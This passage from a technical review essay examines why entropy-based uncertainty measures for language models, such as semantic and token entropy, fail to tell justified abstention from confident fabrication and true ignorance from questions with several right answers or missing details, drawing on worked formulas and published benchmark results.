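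One possible defence is that uncertainty describes what a model believes, so an accurate measure should report high confidence when the model has firmly learned a falsehood, and the fault lies in the training. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction between belief and truth, but reply that measuring belief does not protect someone who needs to know whether an answer is true. They add that researchers already judge these measures by how well they predict correctness, which is true at least of papers that present semantic entropy as a way to detect errors.

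A better defence is that consistent answers are evidence of truth when errors are arbitrary. Suppose a model picks at random among five plausible wrong answers. The chance that ten samples all agree is 5 × (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in two million. Ten matching answers therefore almost rule out this kind of guessing, even though no answer is checked against the facts. This argument holds even if the method is only clustering, because a pattern among outputs can be correlated with something outside them.

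Results on ordinary factual questions support the defence. Raveendran and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on five sets of trivia, search, biomedical and arithmetic questions. The AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.665 to 0.890 across the 20 combinations, and it beat entropy over exact wordings in 18 of them. The counted form did nearly as well as the weighted one. These models, which include Llama 2 and Falcon, are older, and AUROCs for newer models have been somewhat lower. Ma and colleagues obtained 0.70 to 0.77 over all their questions, whether or not the answers were unanimous. The average for Braun and colleagues' reasoning models was lower still, and barely above the average for token entropy.

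Chen and colleagues object that such averages come mostly from easy cases, in which the model wavers and is wrong. They would instead set a very low false-alarm rate, such as one correct answer in a thousand, and count how many errors a measure still catches. Under that rule, semantic entropy would catch some errors where the model's answers vary, but no threshold can flag a unanimous wrong answer without flagging every unanimous right one. Catching unanimous errors requires a second signal, such as a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

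## Why a justified "I don't know" scores as certainty

Suppose someone asks a model who composed an unsigned minuet that no scholar has been able to attribute. The model replies "I don't know" with probability 0.95 and "Mozart" with probability 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. A model with the two probabilities swapped has the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on what the replies mean. A model that almost always admits ignorance therefore gets the same score as one that almost always fabricates an answer. If each model always gave its more likely reply, both would score zero.

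Weaver (1949) warned that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information, because information theory measures how freely the sender can choose among messages. If a model always gives the same reply, there is no choice among messages, so the entropy is zero whether or not the reply makes sense.

Grouping responses by meaning doesn't help, because the score still depends only on how the responses are distributed across the groups, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. Rescaling the score doesn't help either, because any formula that uses only entropy gives equal scores for equal entropies. *HalluScan* (2026), for example, divides semantic entropy by its largest possible value to get a hallucination score between 0 and 1. A model that names Mozart every time gets 0, the best possible score, and so does a model that always says "I don't know".

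Researchers nevertheless tend to describe low entropy in ways that make sense only when the model gives a definite answer. *HalluScan* takes it to suggest factual grounding, and Raveendran and colleagues take it to suggest high confidence in a single answer. *FAITH* (2026) describes a model with zero semantic entropy as completely certain, but it also checks six sampled responses against a reference answer before concluding that the model knows the answer. This check measures correctness, which entropy does not, but it can't be used on unanswerable questions because they have no correct answer.

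Anyone can tell "I don't know" from "Mozart" by reading the reply, which is why the problem has practical remedies. But software that ranks models or flags responses often uses only the entropy score. Given only that score, zero entropy would be useful evidence of abstention only if models rarely fabricated the same answer every time.

Models do often repeat themselves. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten responses to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that all ten fell into one group for 40% of them. On those questions, scores based on variation between samples were all zero, so they couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The responses were grouped by comparing pairs of adjacent words; when they were grouped by similarity of meaning instead, the figure was 79%. The rate also varies by model. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-14B gave a single group of responses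 on 28.5% of questions after training on human preferences, compared with 1.0% before it. For Zephyr, a preference-trained version of Mistral, the figure was only 4.0%, up from zero for its base model.

Token entropy can avoid the tie, because two replies that never change in meaning can still differ in how predictable their words are. On the questions where all ten responses agreed, Liu found that token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.603. The label-swapping argument doesn't rule this out, since it applies to distributions with the same probabilities, and real abstentions and fabrications may have different ones. But this link depends on how a particular model tends to respond, and it can reverse. Mason and Anand note that fabrications often have low entropy, and Liu found that in 12 of TruthfulQA's 24 categories, token entropy tended to be higher for right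 answers than for wrong ones.

### When a model abstains only some of the time

Most models neither always abstain nor always answer. Suppose a model abstains with probability q and otherwise picks at random among K inventions, all equally likely. Each invention then has probability (1 − q)/K, and the entropy is

H = −q log₂ q − K × ((1 − q)/K) × log₂((1 − q)/K)

The K in front cancels the K below the line. Splitting the last logarithm into log₂(1 − q) − log₂ K gives

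H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) + (1 − q) log₂ K

The first two terms are the entropy of a yes/no event with probability q, written h(q), so

H = h(q) + (1 − q) log₂ K

The term h(q) measures how unpredictable the decision to abstain is. The rest measures how unpredictable the invention is, and it counts only for the share of replies that contain one. With four possible inventions, the results are:

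| Probability of abstaining, q | h(q) | (1 − q) log₂ 4 | Entropy H, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of H with respect to q is log₂((1 − q)/q) − log₂ K, so entropy peaks at q = 1/(K + 1), where the abstention is exactly as likely as each invention. For an unanswerable question, a higher q is always better, but entropy rises with q only up to the peak and then falls. The peak comes at 20% abstention with four inventions and at 5% with nineteen, so for a model that invents freely, entropy falls over nearly all of the improvement.

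Ranking models by entropy is therefore misleading whether higher or lower entropy is treated as better. A model that never abstains and a model that abstains half the time both score 2.00 bits. Treating high entropy as a sign of proper caution would put the model that abstains 20% of the time above the one that abstains 80% of the time, even though the first fabricates four times as often. Reversing the ranking would order those two correctly, but would put a model that always gives the same invented answer above both.

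That last model corresponds to K = 1, where the formula reduces to h(q). If training gradually teaches it to abstain, its entropy rises from zero to 1 bit when it abstains half the time, then falls back to zero when it always abstains. Its entropy is 0.47 bits whether it abstains 10% or 90% of the time.

Small samples can also miss fabrications. If a model abstains with probability 0.9, ten samples will all be abstentions about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The estimated entropy is then zero, even though the model fabricates one reply in ten on average.

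### The three models and Shakespeare's breakfast

In the example of Shakespeare's breakfast, the same calculation gives the scattered model an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if it names a different meal in each of its twenty replies. The fixed model, which answers bread and cheese every time, and the abstaining model both score zero. Treating high entropy as appropriate uncertainty therefore picks out the scattered model, which fabricated twenty times. The abstaining model does no better if low entropy is treated as a sign of reliability, because it ties with the fixed model, which also fabricated twenty times. No entropy threshold can separate the abstaining model, the only one that behaved well, from both of the others.

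The share of replies that are abstentions and the spread of the remaining replies together distinguish the three models. The scattered and fixed models never abstain, but the scattered model's replies have a spread of 4.32 bits and the fixed model's have none. The abstaining model always abstains, so it has no remaining replies to measure.

Even these two numbers don't show whether a model behaved well, because that depends on the question. A model that said "I don't know" twenty times when asked for the capital of Australia would have the same pair as the abstaining model, and one that said "Canberra" twenty times would have the same pair as the fixed model. Someone has to establish whether the question is answerable before judging the model's behavior.

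### Abstentions in different words

So far an abstention has counted as a single outcome, but models abstain in many ways. "Nobody knows" implies "I don't know", since "nobody" includes the speaker, but the reverse does not hold, because others may know what the speaker doesn't. The two-way entailment test should therefore put these replies in separate groups. "The question does not say" belongs in a third group because it reports a missing detail.

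Suppose a model answers "I don't know" in four of ten samples, "nobody knows" in three and "the question does not say" in three. If the program puts each wording in its own group, the semantic entropy is 1.57 bits. This is higher than the 1.30 bits for the model that named three different host cities for the 1904 Olympics, even though the abstaining model made nothing up. Good abstention can therefore look like certainty or like confusion, depending on how consistently the model words it.

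The formula extends to this case. If Hₐ is the entropy among the abstentions and H_f the entropy among the fabrications, then

H = h(q) + q Hₐ + (1 − q) H_f

A model that abstains 80% of the time, using three equally common phrasings, and otherwise picks among four equally likely invented answers has an output entropy of 2.39 bits. If it never abstained, its entropy would be 2.00 bits.

The simplest repair is to merge all abstentions into one group, which makes Hₐ zero, but the differences between abstentions can matter. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer from flawed documents, has separate labels for defects such as ambiguity, false premises and missing facts. One of its false-premise examples is a company's non-existent "Mars division". If a user asks who runs it, "the document does not name its head" is an abstention, but it wrongly implies that the division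 exists. Merging this answer with "there is no Mars division" hides that mistake.

Vague replies cause a similar problem. In its manual check of responses, *SEAT* (2025) counted only explicit admissions of ignorance as abstentions, not partial guesses or vague hedging. It also preferred "I do not know who wrote Harry Potter" to a bare "I don't know" because the longer reply shows that the model understood the question. A model that followed this preference would word its abstentions differently for each question, but it could still word them consistently for any one question. Only variation among answers to the same question affects semantic entropy.

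Token entropy depends on wording even more directly. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models to decline harmful requests with either a stock refusal followed by an explanation or the explanation alone. Llama 3.1 8B had lower first-token entropy when trained with the stock refusal, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resembled them. These refusals were about safety, not ignorance, but a stock opening such as "I don't know" would probably have the same effect. Two models could then abstain on the same questions but have different token entropies because only one had learned a set phrase.

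### Four proposed repairs

Someone who wants to keep entropy as a measure of uncertainty could change what it covers or how a system uses it. The table applies four such changes to the breakfast question.

| Procedure | Scattered model | Fixed model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all responses | 4.32 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Drop abstentions before scoring | 4.32 bits | 0 bits | No score |
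| Measure entropy over attempted answers | 4.32 bits | 0 bits | No score |
| Force a guess and measure its spread | 4.32 bits | 0 bits | 0 to 4.32 bits |
| Abstain when entropy is high | Now abstains | Still fabricates | Still abstains |

A grader can label each response and exclude the questions on which the model abstained. An "I don't know" repeated across samples then no longer counts as a confident answer. It also no longer counts as an error, as it does in some studies. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives refusals and hallucinations the same label because its goal is to find a correct response where one exists. If semantic entropy were tested with those labels, every repeated "I don't know" would count as a missed hallucination.

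The choice makes little difference on ordinary trivia. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) labeled refusals separately and found that they made up at most 5.87% of responses for any combination of model and question set. On unanswerable questions, though, abstaining is the correct response. If a model abstains on 95 of 100 such questions and fabricates answers to the other five, dropping the abstentions leaves only the five failures, and the score doesn't reflect how rare they were.

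The procedure also needs a reliable way to spot abstentions. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing* searched for phrases such as "don't know" and "can't", but also found them in ordinary answers, such as one about the song "Can't Hold Me Down".

**Measuring entropy over attempted answers.** A program can drop only the abstaining samples for each question, rather than the whole question, and compute entropy over the rest. This leaves only H_f in the formula, the spread among the fabrications. It is reasonable to measure how much the model's answers vary when it does answer, and the wording of abstentions no longer affects the result.

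But H_f doesn't depend on q. If the model chooses among four equally likely fabrications, H_f is 2 bits whether it fabricates every time or once in a hundred replies, and H_f is undefined if it never fabricates. H_f is also hard to estimate for models that behave well. If a model abstains 80% of the time, ten samples contain two attempted answers on average, and two answers can show at most 1 bit of entropy. More than a third of the time, the samples will contain only one attempt, which gives a score of zero, or none, which gives no score. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* notes that estimates based on counting groups are generally too low, and discarding samples makes this worse.

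A score computed only on attempted answers also depends on how readily the model answers. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, gave models instructions that made them more or less cautious on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. In all five models with a reported comparison, accuracy on attempted answers was higher in the most cautious run than in the least cautious one, although the models' knowledge had not changed. Entropy over attempted answers would probably shift too, since a cautious model tends to skip the questions on which its answers would vary most.

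A third approach is to forbid abstention and measure how much the guesses vary. Pan and colleagues force guesses for a different purpose. They let the model answer or refuse each question, then repeat the refused questions with an instruction that requires an answer. The second round shows whether the model refused questions it could have answered correctly. From both rounds, they estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong.

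Forcing an abstaining model to guess gives it a score, which may reveal hidden knowledge if the question is answerable. If a model says "I don't know" but names Canberra in all twenty forced guesses, it was probably too cautious. The spread of guesses is harder to interpret when the question is unanswerable. A historian made to guess what Shakespeare ate for breakfast might say "bread and ale" every time, because it was a common meal, and still be right that no record survives. Another historian might vary the guess. Both were justified in abstaining, so the spread of their guesses shows only whether one answer is more plausible than the others.

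Checking for correctness doesn't help either, because no guess counts as correct. Pan and colleagues had this problem with two sets of questions based on unreliable passages, one of which was unanswerable. Neither set had the correct answers their index requires, so they mixed these questions with an equal number of ordinary ones.

A system can also use entropy to decide when to abstain. It samples several draft answers, computes their entropy, and replies "I don't know" if the entropy exceeds a threshold. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* evaluates this use with rejection accuracy, which is the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system refuses those with the highest entropy. The paper summarizes the results over many thresholds by the area under the curve.

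This is the most useful of the four because it changes what the user sees. With a threshold of 1 bit, the system would withhold the scattered model's invented meals but pass on the fixed model's bread and cheese, whose entropy is zero. It would also pass on the abstaining model's drafts as answers, which is right only because those drafts happen to be abstentions.

The trigger uses the entropy of the drafts, not the entropy of the final replies. The scattered model's drafts have an entropy of 4.32 bits, which makes the finished system say "I don't know" every time, so its replies have an entropy of zero. The same reversal should occur if developers build the trigger into the model, as *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) did by training a model to say "I don't know the answer" to high-entropy questions. A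 later audit that looked for high entropy in such a model would miss the questions on which the training had worked.

### Training to abstain can raise token entropy

One recent experiment seems to contradict the claim that good abstention has low entropy. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied underspecified questions, which leave out a fact needed for a unique answer. Reasoning models often detect the omission but answer anyway. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model detected the missing information in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%.

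They compared two kinds of training. Plain reinforcement learning rewarded the model for abstaining on underspecified questions and for answering the others correctly. Judge-Then-Solve also required the model to first examine the question and write ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE, and to stop reasoning if it wrote UNANSWERABLE. With this method, the DeepSeek model abstained on 88.5% of underspecified questions, and a Qwen model went from 21.1% to 72.4%. The DeepSeek model's correct answers on complete questions fell slightly, from 91.8% to 86.8%.

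Token entropy on underspecified questions rose with the new method. The figures below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Gu and colleagues list them by training method and do not name the model.

| Training | AbstentionBench questions | Missing-premise questions | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4038 | 0.2827 | 0.3594 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.4210 | 0.3339 | 0.3886 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 0.8436 | 0.4529 | 0.6251 |

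Gu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a geometry question that asks for the probability that three points all lie closer together than the radius of a circle. The question omits how the points are chosen and how distance is measured. The untrained model filled in the usual assumptions and began calculating, with a mean entropy of 0.261 nats. The Judge-Then-Solve model abstained, with a mean entropy of 0.672 nats, peaking at the words that named the missing details. They conclude that the training preserves uncertainty about unsupported assumptions and turns it into abstention.

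Token entropy can be high in a response that ends in a firm abstention because it covers every choice of words along the way. Let Y be the whole text and D the final decision to answer or abstain. Since the text determines the decision, the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(D) + H(Y | D)

H(D) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(Y | D) is the uncertainty about the wording once the decision is known. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and at 50 of them chooses with equal probability between two options, such as "the sampling method" and "the way of sampling". If every version ends in UNANSWERABLE, then H(D) is zero and H(Y | D) is 50 bits, an average entropy of 0.25 bits per token. A second model writes 199 fixed tokens and then chooses between ANSWERABLE and UNANSWERABLE with equal probability. Its H(D) is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, but its average entropy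 is only 0.005 bits per token.

Research on reasoning models supports this separation. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers sometimes raised average token entropy while lowering the entropy of the final answers. Much of the entropy during reasoning has little to do with the conclusion. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan the solution. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus among researchers on whether such tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or just a model's uncertainty.

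The shorter responses may also explain some of the rise in entropy per token. On underspecified questions, the average response fell from 2,606 to 349 tokens for the DeepSeek model and from 2,839 to 343 for the Qwen model. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of reasoning tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy, so cutting routine calculation raises the average. Multiplying the mean entropies by these lengths gives roughly 1,000 nats per response before training and a little over 200 after it, for both models. By this rough estimate, learning to abstain lowered the total entropy of a response even though it raised the entropy per token.

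Length can't be the full explanation, because total entropy also rose in the geometry example, from about 100 nats over 384 tokens to about 142 nats over 212 tokens. The interpretation Gu and colleagues favour, that the model spreads its probability over several readings of an incomplete question, may therefore be partly right. But the plain reinforcement learning results are evidence against treating token entropy as a general sign of this. That training roughly tripled both models' abstention rates, while mean token entropy rose only from 0.359 to 0.389 nats. The large increase came with Judge-Then-Solve, which also taught the model a new response format, and Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once.

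A more direct test would measure entropy at the point where the model writes ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. Even if the model gave the two labels equal probability, that choice would add only about 0.003 bits per token to the average over a 349-token response.

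## Questions with many right answers or missing details

Entropy can mislead even when a model never abstains, because answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. Suppose someone is asked whether a fair coin will land heads and whether an unfamiliar chemical compound dissolves in water. They have no reason to favour either answer to either question, so they give each a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Only the uncertainty about the compound reflects ignorance, because a chemistry handbook would remove it, whereas someone who knows the coin is fair has nothing left to look up.

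*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* similarly compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias. It represents the unknown coin by a set of distributions, one for each possible bias, instead of a single distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.5. A language model produces only one distribution over its answers, and that distribution can be the same in both cases. It can also stay the same as evidence accumulates. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that as a learner watches more tosses of a fair coin, its epistemic uncertainty vanishes and its aleatoric uncertainty rises to the maximum. The entropy of the learner's prediction can still be 1 bit throughout.

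### Several right answers

If a question has N equally good answers and a model gives each with probability 1/N, the entropy is

H = −N × (1/N) × log₂(1/N) = log₂ N

A model that is asked for a desert animal and names one of eight with equal probability has an output entropy of 3 bits. A model that can't identify which hormone a patient lacks, and picks among eight with equal probability, has the same entropy. Grouping the responses by meaning doesn't lower the entropy of the animal answers, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things.

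In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 12,000 questions about subjects such as awards, rivers and political offices. Each question had one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers grew, Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate, but the confidence calculated from its semantic entropy fell.

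| Right answers | Accuracy (%) | Confidence from semantic entropy (%) | Stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 60.8 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 49.7 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 92.3 |

Stated confidence hardly moved, but it was far too high throughout.

Confidence fell more in larger models. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, confidence based on agreement among samples fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter one. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the larger model has learned more of the right answers and alternates among them.

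One proposal is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of measuring how evenly the answers split. If a model knows two headache drugs and nearly always names one or the other, the total is close to 1, however it divides its replies between them. If it guesses among hundreds of names, the total is low because a few samples cover little of its distribution. On a mixture of all the questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.725 for semantic entropy and 0.753 for simple agreement. The gain is modest, and the total would also be high for a model that concentrated its probability on two wrong answers.

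### Three versions of each question

Missing details have a different effect from several right answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared the two by writing each question in three versions. One has a single right answer, one asks for any one of several right answers, and one leaves out a detail, so answering it requires asking what the user means. They kept 539 triplets after human checks and tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models: GPT-4.1, two Llama models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B.

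They scored each measure by its prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio compares the gain in average correctness from discarding the most uncertain answers with the gain from discarding wrong answers first. A score of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is ideal. To measure stated confidence, they showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct.

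| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with underspecified questions mixed in | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

These are averages over the five models. All 16 measures did worse on average once the questions had several right answers or lacked details.

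When a question has several right answers, correct replies get higher uncertainty scores, as the log N formula predicts, so their scores overlap more with those of wrong replies. A missing detail lowers the scores, because models usually pick one reading without mentioning it. A model asked which club first won "all three of those tournaments" might treat them as the three main European cups and answer "Juventus" every time. Its entropy would be zero, although the user never named the tournaments. Goloburda and colleagues found that uncertainty was lower for underspecified questions than for complete questions that the models got wrong. A threshold set to catch ordinary errors would therefore miss many questions that needed clarification.

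Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on 3.5% of the underspecified questions and Qwen on 0.7%. The other three models never asked. The instruction to answer in one sentence and provide "only the answer" probably contributed to these low rates, so we can't infer from them how often the models would ask in an ordinary conversation.

The change also varied widely between models. On questions with several right answers, the ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for Qwen and rose slightly for the smaller Llama model. The two strongest models account for nearly 90% of the average drop, which fits the finding that the decline is larger for models with more knowledge. But the ratios for these two models depend on few errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 single-answer questions and 44 several-answer questions wrong.

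Stated confidence varied even more. For GPT-4.1 it was excellent when there was one right answer, at 0.855, but fell to 0.295 with several right answers and 0.305 with underspecified questions mixed in. For Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 0.764 to 0.076 with several right answers. But when details were missing, it was the best of the 16 measures for both Llama and Qwen, at about 0.53. Some models can apparently recognize a problem with a question when asked about their answer, even though they didn't mention it when answering.

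A missing detail can also raise entropy, because the model may switch between readings from one sample to the next and give different answers. Neither high nor low entropy is therefore a reliable sign of ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested semantic entropy on AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54.

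### When entropy tracks ignorance

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a formal explanation of why entropy works on trivia but fails on questions with several right answers. They assume that every question has a true distribution of answers, p\*, which they compare with the model's distribution, p. The cross-entropy between the two splits into two parts:

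CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p), where KL(p\* ‖ p) = Σ p\*ᵢ log₂(p\*ᵢ / pᵢ)

H(p\*) is the real variability among right answers. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and the paper uses it to define the model's ignorance.

If a question has one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and ignorance is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees ignorance. For example, an entropy of 2 bits over four candidate answers means that each has a probability of 0.25. The right answer has at most that probability, so ignorance is at least 2 bits.

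Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee because it means that the model puts most of its probability on one answer, which may be wrong. Tomov and colleagues can show only that such errors must be rare if the model does well on average and often gives confident answers. Such a model can still repeat the same wrong answer in every sample for some questions.

Neither guarantee holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If both are right and equally common, the model's distribution matches the true one and its ignorance is zero. If only one is right, its ignorance is 1 bit. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so neither entropy nor any other formula that uses only that distribution can distinguish them.

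The paper proves this for any number of possible answers, K. Whatever distribution a model has, its ignorance is zero if the true distribution is identical. Its ignorance is at least log₂ K if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, because the model can give that answer a probability of at most 1/K.

Combining several models doesn't avoid the problem. A fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, so a question asking for one of these has three right answers. If one model always answers heat, another fuel and the third oxygen, they disagree as much as possible, but their average matches a true distribution that gives each answer one third.

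To test the argument, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions, which they estimated from how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For the fire question, they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They built two sets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553, and compared them with single-answer trivia. They scored each uncertainty measure by the chance that it correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, so guessing would score 0.5.

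Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia, 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\* and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. The score for disagreement among three models fell from at least 0.85 on trivia to about 0.50 on MAQA\*. On the questions with the most real variability, higher scores on many measures went with less ignorance instead of more.

Progress on trivia can be misleading. With larger versions of Google's Gemma 3, semantic entropy became better at ranking trivia questions but worse at ranking those in MAQA\*.

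| Model | Trivia | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

A small model's answers often vary because it has learned none of the right ones, so high entropy still indicates a lack of knowledge. In the largest model, high entropy is more likely to come from having learned several right answers.

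The proof is sound, but the experiments use a demanding definition of ignorance. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire question is right every time, and a user who wants one correct answer would not call it ignorant. But the paper's method gives it about 2.7 bits of ignorance, because its distribution is far from the one estimated from Wikipedia. This matters in practice because the entropy of the instruction-tuned models was zero for most questions, even those with several right answers. When Wang and colleagues tested only whether the answer was right, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.789 on single-answer questions to 0.725 on the full mixture, still well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

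### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Several researchers have tried to measure ambiguity separately by varying the interpretation of a question. In clarification ensembling, a program writes several clarified versions of a question and samples answers to each. It then subtracts the average entropy within the versions from the entropy of all the answers together:

Ambiguity = H(answers) − average of H(answers to one clarified version)

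Suppose a user asks when the series *The Office* ended, and the British and American versions are equally likely readings. If a model always answers 2003 for the British version and 2013 for the American one, the total entropy is 1 bit and the entropy within each version is zero. The method therefore attributes the whole bit to ambiguity.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out that the model's ignorance can distort this calculation. A model that knows only the American series might answer 2013 for both versions, which would hide the ambiguity. A model might also give different answers for two clarifications that differ only in wording, which would look like ambiguity where there is none.

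An alternative method uses clarifications of the question instead of answers. A program generates the clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and computes entropy over the groups. Some versions first estimate how likely each reading is. Across text questions, image questions and requests for database queries, the best version detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. Most of that improvement came from the database queries, and the two approaches performed almost equally well on AmbigQA. The best version also needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

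An AUROC of 0.633 is still low, and the method measures only ambiguity in the question. A request to name a desert animal has one interpretation, so the method would give it a score of zero whether the model knew eight animals or none. Nahum and colleagues say such questions are out of scope.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to adjust the uncertainty score. With Qwen3 14B, this raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA. On TriviaQA, where only about 16% of questions are ambiguous, the ratio rose from 0.641 to 0.759.

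Separating ambiguity from ignorance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The classifier's AUROC for ambiguity was only 0.61 to 0.73, yet its predictions helped more than the true labels, which raised the ratio on AmbigQA to just 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes/no label. The classifier may also have picked up other signs that an answer is wrong. For example, the question of how many levels *Pac-Man* has can be correctly answered with 256 or 21, depending on whether levels count after the difficulty stops rising. The adjustment cut the predicted chance of error on this question from 73.8% to zero, although the classifier gave the question only a 53% chance of being ambiguous.

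Iterative prompting, designed to isolate ignorance, did much worse. It tests whether a model changes its answer after seeing other answers in the prompt, on the assumption that a model with real knowledge will not. The method's ratio on AmbigQA was 0.014, about the same as discarding at random.

Comparing different models can reveal some ignorance that a single model's entropy misses, including some errors that the model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even in the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, disagreement with other models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. But the difference shrank as the model's own answers became more varied, which is when a user would need help telling several right answers from ignorance.

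New evidence should also change a well-informed prediction less than an ignorant one. Suppose two observers begin with no view about a coin's bias. One sees one head in two tosses and the other sees twenty heads in forty, so both give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first observer should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) used this idea to test nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. It measured how many new tosses it took to equal the weight of a model's existing estimate. For an ideal observer who had seen 64 tosses, the number would be 64.

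The language models gave the same 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed each result, and as much as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. How much they responded to new evidence therefore depended heavily on how the prompt presented the old evidence. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 new ones in either format. Writing out the counts works for evidence in the prompt, but a model has no list of evidence to count for facts it learned in training.

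*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured ignorance more directly by building simulated worlds in which the true probability of every outcome can be calculated. In one, a program draws a scientific paper's qualities and a random adjustment, then applies a fixed rule to decide whether a journal or conference accepts the paper. The model reads a memo that omits some of this information. The exact chance of acceptance is the total probability of the combinations of qualities and adjustment that fit the memo and lead to acceptance, divided by the total probability of all combinations that fit the memo.

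For one memo, this chance is 0.86. Reports of 0.86 and 0.14 have the same entropy, but a model that reports 0.86 has no ignorance in the KL sense, while one that reports 0.14 has almost 1.9 bits of it.

The benchmark also showed that more information doesn't always improve a model's probabilities. With 50 example memos and their outcomes, average divergence on peer review fell from 0.248 to 0.203 nats for Jev, a model designed for making decisions, but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model. Both models improved on a similar task about companies defaulting on debt. Dai and colleagues could measure divergence only because they wrote the rules that generate the outcomes. For an ordinary user's question, nobody has the true distribution.

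## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

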